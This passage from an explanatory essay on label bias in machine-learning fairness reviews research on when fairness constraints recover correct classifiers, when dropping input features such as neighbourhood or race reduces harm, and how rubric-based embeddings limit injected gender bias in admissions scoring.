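*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, adds evidence from the student data, where the bias came from people. For methods trained on the biased labels, greater fairness came with lower accuracy on those labels but higher accuracy on the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to have the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the unbiased labels. Lenders and Calders had found that two fairness methods were less accurate on the exam results than no intervention, so even on these data, fairness methods don't always improve accuracy.

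### Which criteria survive biased labels?

Satisfying a fairness criterion is easier than recovering the right classifier. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies a firm that accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold. The firm chooses the most profitable thresholds that satisfy a criterion on biased data, and the paper checks whether the criterion also holds on the true labels.

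| Label flips | Statistical parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group become negative | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group become positive | Holds | Generally fails | Holds |

Flipping positives at random leaves the measured true positive rate correct, but it mixes positives into the labelled negatives and so can distort the false positive rate. Flipping negatives at random leaves the false positive rate correct but can distort the true positive rate. Demographic parity doesn't depend on labels, so neither kind of flip affects it. Equalized odds needs both rates to be correct, so either kind can distort it. Errors in the features generally distort all of these criteria.

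Experiments on the Adult and German credit datasets mostly agreed with this table. The exception was on German credit, where requiring equal true positive rates still worked when labels were flipped in the advantaged group, probably because there were few people whose labels could be flipped and the true positive rates were already high.

Even when the criterion holds, the firm's thresholds are too high for both groups. Blum and Stangl's model hides this problem because it has no borderline applicants. Suppose instead that repayment probabilities vary smoothly and have the same distribution in both neighbourhoods. Equal opportunity and parity then each require one common cut-off. Among all applicants with true probability p, the share with an approval on file is

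(1 − r)p + rp(1 − β) = p(1 − rβ)

The most accurate common cut-off on the files is therefore 0.5/(1 − rβ), which is 0.625 when r = 1/3 and β = 0.6. The classifier treats the neighbourhoods equally, but it rejects everyone with a repayment probability between 0.5 and 0.625, all of whom it should accept. In Blum and Stangl's model, nobody is in that range, because promising applicants have a probability of 0.8 and unpromising ones 0.2. Their recovery condition is equivalent to this common cut-off being below 1 − η.

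A constraint that shifts the decision thresholds can still be much better than no constraint. Liao and Naghizadeh took repayment probabilities for FICO credit scores as the truth and lowered those of Black borrowers in the training data. An unconstrained lender excluded Black borrowers entirely even at relatively low bias rates, while every constraint they tested prevented this. Thresholds rose less under equal opportunity than under parity. They prove that when the disadvantaged group's base rate is low enough, parity is more sensitive than equal opportunity to a small amount of bias and costs the firm more. So parity withstands more kinds of label error, but equal opportunity may lead to better decisions when the errors are one-sided.

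### Extending the theorem

Sharma and Deshpande remove some of the model's restrictions. In their proof, they express the constrained classifier as two cut-offs on the true probability, one for each group. Recovery succeeds as long as both cut-offs fall in the gap between unpromising and promising applicants. The error rate can therefore vary from person to person, provided it never exceeds some maximum below one half, the base rates remain equal, and the recovery condition holds with that maximum in place of η.

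If the data have no gap, a bank can create one by not automatically deciding borderline applications. Sharma and Deshpande prove that equal opportunity then recovers the right decisions for all other applicants if the same condition holds and those decisions satisfy equal opportunity on the true labels. With r = 1/3 and β = 0.6, the bank would have to set aside everyone with a repayment probability between about 0.375 and 0.625. Staff could review these cases, but if the same officers did so, their prejudice would again affect the decisions, and it does the most damage in borderline cases.

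Another version allows any data and any family of classifiers, but it requires the best classifier to be robust, meaning that it stays the best when the true probabilities are distorted by up to a small amount ε. For label flips alone, the condition simplifies to rβ ≤ ε. With equal base rates, rβ is the share of all true positives whose labels the bias flips, so this result is most useful when the disadvantaged group is small or the bias is mild. A bank would also struggle to check robustness, because the definition refers to the true labels.

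Sharma and Deshpande also consider recurring bias, such as when each stage of a process distorts the labels from the previous stage. If every stage flips 20% of the remaining positives, the combined bias rate is 20% after one stage and 36% after two. With r = 1/2 and η = 0.4, equal opportunity recovers the right classifier at bias rates up to one third, so it would work after the first stage but fail after the second.

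### Unequal base rates and limited data

The best classifier must still satisfy the constraint on the true labels. With η = 0.2, if half of the richer neighbourhood looks promising but only 30% of the poorer one does, the best classifier's true positive rates are 80% and 63%, so equal opportunity would rule it out even if the records were perfect.

Equalized odds can recover the best classifier from data with missing positives in the minority group if the base rates are equal. To measure how much this condition matters, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated such data in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, trained classifiers under equalized odds, and counted how often the predictions matched those of the best classifier. With base rates of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, predictions for the minority matched only 42% of the time, worse than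 random guessing.

They also tested how much data recovery needs when the base rates are equal:

| Training examples | Average match with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

The model had only seven parameters. With 3,000 examples, training without a constraint gave better results than training with one when 20% or less of the minority's positives were missing. The test was demanding because η was 0.4, so even the best classifier misclassified 40% of people. More informative features should reduce the data needed, but a small lender can't assume that the theorem applies to its data.

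Akpinar and colleagues also report that equalized odds failed under label bias. Blum and Stangl had already shown that it does, so this is weak evidence against their main result. But some of the simulations had label errors in both directions, and the algebra shows that equal opportunity would fail in those too. Wang and colleagues likewise found that fairness constraints on such labels can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

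Base rates can also change after training, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Researchers call this label shift. Brown and Dai trained fairness methods on data with equal base rates and biased labels, then tested them on data with different base rates and different label flips. Most methods again held up well, and the biases in the training and test labels did not interact in any complicated way. Two exceptions were calibrated equalized odds, which was sensitive to the type of bias in the training labels, and a reweighting method, which could appear unfair on test labels with two-sided flips even when it was fair on the true ones.

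It is odd that more methods did not have the reweighting method's problem. Suppose the base rate is 30%, a quarter of the favoured group's negative labels flip to positive, and a quarter of the disadvantaged group's positive labels flip to negative. Of 1,000 people in the favoured group, 475 would have a positive label, but only 300 of them would deserve it. A perfect classifier would have a measured true positive rate of 63% for the favoured group and 100% for the disadvantaged one. Any accurate method should therefore look unfair on these test labels, so the good scores of most methods need an explanation.

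## Can the choice of input features limit the damage?

A classifier can treat a neighbourhood differently only if its inputs reveal where people live. In the first loan example, a classifier given the neighbourhood learned a repayment rate of 72% for modest-income applicants from the poorer one and rejected them at the bank's 75% cut-off, although 80% would repay. If half of the modest-income applicants live in each neighbourhood, a classifier without that feature learns 76%, the average of 72% and 80%, and accepts them all. It predicts the labels in the bank's files less accurately but predicts actual repayment more accurately.

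This contradicts the usual advice to give a model every available feature. Julian Nyarko, a co-author of the main study on this question, sums up the attitude behind that advice as "It can't hurt, right?" in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024).

### When an extra feature hurts

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two models trained on the recorded label Ỹ. The simple one uses the features X and predicts Ŷ_X = E[Ỹ | X], the average recorded label among people with those features. The complex one also uses Z, one or more extra features, and predicts Ŷ_XZ = E[Ỹ | X, Z]. Their Theorem 1, in the version that *Science Advances* published in 2024, gives the difference between the two models' squared errors on the true label:

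E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = E[Var(Ỹ | X)] − E[Var(Ỹ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

If the left side is positive, the extra feature makes predictions of the truth worse. On the right, the first two terms together measure how much the feature improves predictions of the recorded label, which is never negative. Any such improvement therefore makes predictions of the truth worse unless the last term offsets it. The last term contains a covariance, which is positive when, among people with the same X, those who get a higher score from the complex model tend to have higher true outcomes.

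For the modest-income applicants, knowing the neighbourhood reduces the squared error on the files by 0.0016. People in both neighbourhoods are equally likely to repay, so the covariance is zero and the squared error on repayment rises by 0.0016.

The theorem implies that a yes-or-no feature helps only if, among people who are otherwise alike, the true difference between those who have it and those who don't is more than half the recorded difference. At the second bank, half of the 20-point gap in approvals is real if β is 0.25, so models with and without the neighbourhood have the same error. The bank should leave the neighbourhood out if there is more prejudice than that, and keep it if there is less.

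A corollary gives an easier test for a single feature whose effect on the prediction is linear, so that Ŷ_XZ = f(X) + cZ. If the complex model's predictions differ from the simple model's, leaving Z out reduces the error on the true label whenever E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero or

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Ỹ, Z | X)])

A developer should drop a feature if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with a higher recorded label but a lower true one, or the reverse. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the half-the-gap rule shows that a feature can do harm even when its associations with the two labels have the same sign.

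### Two people with the same arrest record

The signs can differ even if the neighbourhood has no effect on how people behave. Suppose the police make an arrest for one offence in five in a heavily policed area and for one in ten elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, each have two past arrests. Leaving chance aside, the person from the heavily policed area has committed about 10 offences and the other about 20. Suppose also that the number of offences each person commits tends to move halfway towards an average of 15 in the next period.

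| | Past arrests | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed area | 2 | 20 | 17.5 | 1.75 |

A model that predicts arrests using the area as an input will score the first person higher, which is accurate for arrests but not for crime. A model that uses only the arrest records will give both people the same score, which is less wrong as an estimate of crime.

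Past arrests depend on both policing and offending, and statisticians call a variable with two causes a "collider". Among people with the same number of arrests, those who were policed more heavily offended less on average, because either more policing or more offending could have produced the same record.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work this out in a model where every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The strength of the link from policing to arrests is α, from behaviour to arrests γ, and between past and future behaviour δ. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then

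Cov(future behaviour, neighbourhood | past arrests) = −αγδ

With all three set to 0.4, as in the simulation, this is −0.064. The same calculation for future arrests gives +0.31. Because the signs are opposite, the neighbourhood should be dropped from the input features.

The simulation also allows the neighbourhood to affect behaviour, and the simple model still does better when this effect is weak. According to the formulas, the signs are opposite only until the effect reaches about 0.09, but including the neighbourhood makes predictions of behaviour worse until it reaches about 0.38. An effect of 0.38 is nearly as strong as the other links in the model, so the sign condition misses many cases in which a developer should drop the feature.

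### Felony arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined how this might work using records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic White people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The complex model also included whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

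The rearrests were real, but nobody knows who reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person this probability of a future offence:

P(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending in an ordinary district. In a high-policing district, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

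The researchers tried values of ρ from −2 to 2 and measured how well each model ranked offenders above non-offenders (AUC). The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. All the AUCs were roughly between 68% and 74%, so the choice of model changed the AUC by a few percentage points at most.

The study doesn't establish which model is better for this county, because that depends on ρ, which can't be determined from the arrest data. The collider argument is a reason to expect ρ to be negative, but it could be positive if the police patrol some districts more because more crime happens there.

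### Health costs and health needs

The second case study has a measure of the true outcome. It uses the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released from their study of the hospital risk score. To protect patients' privacy, the released values are synthetic and imitate the originals. Both models predicted future medical costs, the biased label. The complex model had 150 predictors, while the simple one had 128, all about current health, and left out past costs and demographic details, including race.

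Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then counted how many high-need patients (those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year) each model would enrol in the extra-care programme. At every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places, the simple model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients. This is probably because a model given patients' race and past spending can learn that Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, and so give them lower scores.

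This is stronger evidence than the felony study because the outcome wasn't invented to fit an assumption about the feature. But the researchers removed 22 predictors at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the damage.

Leaving out race isn't always safer. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared models that predict whether a patient's cancer will return. Models without race and ethnicity were less well calibrated for minority patients and missed more of their recurrences. Adding race and ethnicity improved both. The theorem allows for this. If the records of recurrence are fairly accurate, a feature that improves predictions of recorded recurrence will usually also improve predictions of actual recurrence.

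### Dropping a feature spreads the bias

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested how the harm from label bias depends on how well the other features predict a person's group. For each dataset, it compared a model's success at this prediction with the gap in true positive rates between groups before and after the paper's label flips.

| Dataset | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 80% of positives flipped |
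|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (gender) | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Adult (gender) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| German credit (age) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Folktables, a census employment dataset (ethnicity) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

These datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison between rows is only suggestive. A better test took Adult and Folktables and removed, one by one, the features most closely related to the group. The more features it removed, the less the gap widened as the labels became more biased.

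Bias can still do substantial harm when the gap is small. On the last three datasets in the table, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too, because a model that can't distinguish the groups spreads the bias over both. The same would happen at the bank if more than 62.5% of its modest-income applicants lived in the poorer neighbourhood. The average would then fall below 75%, and the classifier that doesn't use neighbourhood as an input would reject modest-income applicants from both neighbourhoods.

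### Choosing which features to drop

The sign condition depends on how a feature relates to both the recorded label and the true label. Only the first relationship can be calculated from the files, and the second is in dispute. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using an audited sample, which may be large enough to show whether a model does better with or without the feature even if it is too small for training.

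When true labels are unavailable, they recommend simulating them under a range of plausible assumptions, as in the felony study. They also advise caution with features that have no direct bearing on the risk, since these often add little accuracy and can do harm. This advice is sensible for a table of 150 named predictors but much less helpful for an essay or a letter, where information about a person's group is scattered through the text.

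### What an application reveals

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this problem with 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then added a bias in favour of men:

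Ỹ = Y + S for men, and Ỹ = Y − S for women

Here S is a random number with mean b and standard deviation 1. The value of b ranged from 0 to 2.5, and at 2.5 a man gained an average of five points over an equally good woman.

The model took about 1,000 numbers per applicant as input, and gender was not one of them. These numbers made up embeddings of the applicant's CV, essays, reference letters and transcripts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.

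Social scientists test for discrimination by employers by sending out identical applications under different names. Isley and colleagues adapted this method to measure the model's bias. They made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and other cues, such as fraternity membership. The bias is the average predicted score for the male versions minus the average for the female versions.

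The size of this bias follows from a short argument. Suppose an applicant's file implies a probability π of being a man. The injected bias adds b points on average if the applicant is a man and takes away b if not, for an expected change of

bπ − b(1 − π) = b(2π − 1)

A model that predicts the biased scores well will include this amount in its prediction. If d is the average difference in π between the male and female versions, then

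bias = baseline + 2b × d

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the original scores. In these data it was −0.67, a small advantage for women, and d was 0.912. With b at 2.5, the formula gives a bias of −0.67 + 5 × 0.912 = 3.89 points. A man's name and pronouns were therefore worth almost a quarter of the 16-point range. The biases measured in the experiment matched the formula almost perfectly.

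If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women would fall to practically zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of those admitted would fall too, because less qualified men would replace better qualified women.

The baseline shows that a model can be biased even when its labels are not. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some strengths that are more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute. They propose that missing information about applicants could also explain why Amazon's recruitment tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", a failure that most people blame on biased hiring records.

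The two kinds of bias can also cancel each other out, which by the formula happens when b is about 0.37. The test with swapped names would then show no bias in a model trained on biased scores.

### Removing the signs of gender

Redaction, the obvious remedy, replaces names, pronouns and similar cues with neutral ones before a model reads the application. This makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the measured bias must be zero. But a model could still predict applicants' gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.2%, compared with 99.6% before redaction.

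*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also found that race and gender remained quite predictable from redacted application materials, and points to clues such as past jobs and dialect. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them women's. After redaction, a classifier still guessed the gender correctly 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, depending on the embedding model. The highest figure was for the model that Isley and colleagues used.

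The remaining clues still carry the bias. If a redacted file implies a 70% chance that the applicant is a woman, π is 0.3, and at b = 2.5 the expected penalty is one point. A man with the same kind of file would also lose a point. The name-swap test can't detect this because it changes only the cues that redaction has already removed.

Orthogonalisation goes further by transforming the inputs until they are statistically independent of gender. Any decision based on such inputs must satisfy statistical parity. If women are half of the applicants but 60% of the strongest fifth, the programme would still admit women and men in equal numbers. Isley and colleagues reject the method for this reason and did not test it in their experiment.

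Adversarial training has a similar goal. A second part of the network is trained to predict gender from the internal representation, while the representation is adjusted to make that prediction harder. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that this improved fairness mainly on unredacted CVs, and they recommend using it with redaction rather than instead of it.

A third method, marginalisation, leaves the model alone and averages its predictions for the male and female versions of each application:

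w × (score of the male version) + (1 − w) × (score of the female version)

This also makes the measured bias zero. In the admissions data, however, the advantage the model initially gave women made up for strengths that the embeddings had missed. Averaging removed that advantage along with the injected bias, which penalised women unfairly. Marginalisation generally did better than redaction, but it still admitted far fewer women than Isley and colleagues' approach.

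### Listing what should count

Isley and colleagues instead choose which information a model may use, rather than trying to remove information it shouldn't. They worked with the programme's admissions officers to draw up 396 measures that the officers considered relevant. Language models then scored every application on each measure.

| Source | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic record | 335 | Grades in particular courses, honours, rank of university |
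| Reference letters | 39 | Strength of endorsement, mention of technical skills |
| Essays | 14 | Clarity, grammar, whether the essay answers the question |
| Work history | 8 | Seniority, years in each sector |

A model trained on these "rubric embeddings" had almost no measured bias at any value of b, but that is nearly guaranteed because changing a name doesn't change a grade. The stronger evidence is that, at every level of bias, the rubric model admitted the most gender-balanced class of all the methods tested and the one with the highest true scores. The results were similar when the researchers judged the class by grades or by standardised test scores.

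A "kitchen sink" model with both the rubric and the ordinary embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the rubric model did, but the true scores worse. If the officers' true scores depend only on what is in the rubric, the ordinary embeddings add no information about them once the rubric scores are known. The covariance in the theorem is then zero, so the extra inputs can only help the model learn the bias. The measured difference in error closely matched the theorem's prediction.

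However, the test favours the rubric because the officers who helped write it belong to the programme whose scores served as the truth. The rubric should therefore capture nearly everything those scores reflect. If the programme wanted to predict how students would do on the course instead, the essays might contain useful information that the officers overlook. The original scores may also be biased, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce those biases.

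The injected bias was also unusually simple, since its average size was the same for every woman regardless of her application. Real evaluators may undervalue particular achievements, or give women less credit for a strong reference. A rubric can't prevent that, because the model learns from the biased scores how much each criterion matters. A rubric also takes a lot of staff time to write, and leaving out group membership discards information that can be useful, as in the cancer models.

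Even the simple bias can distort the weights. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, 60% of the women and 20% of the men have worked in public service, and this is the only criterion related to gender. Men make up 25% of the applicants with this experience and 67% of those without it. At b = 2.5, the biased scores fall by an average of 1.25 points for applicants with public service and rise by 0.83 for the rest, so the model will undervalue public service by about two points. In the admissions data, the share of women admitted under the rubric stayed stable as b rose, so this effect was probably small there. Where the effect is larger, swapping the names on applications won't reveal it, because an applicant's record of public service stays the same.
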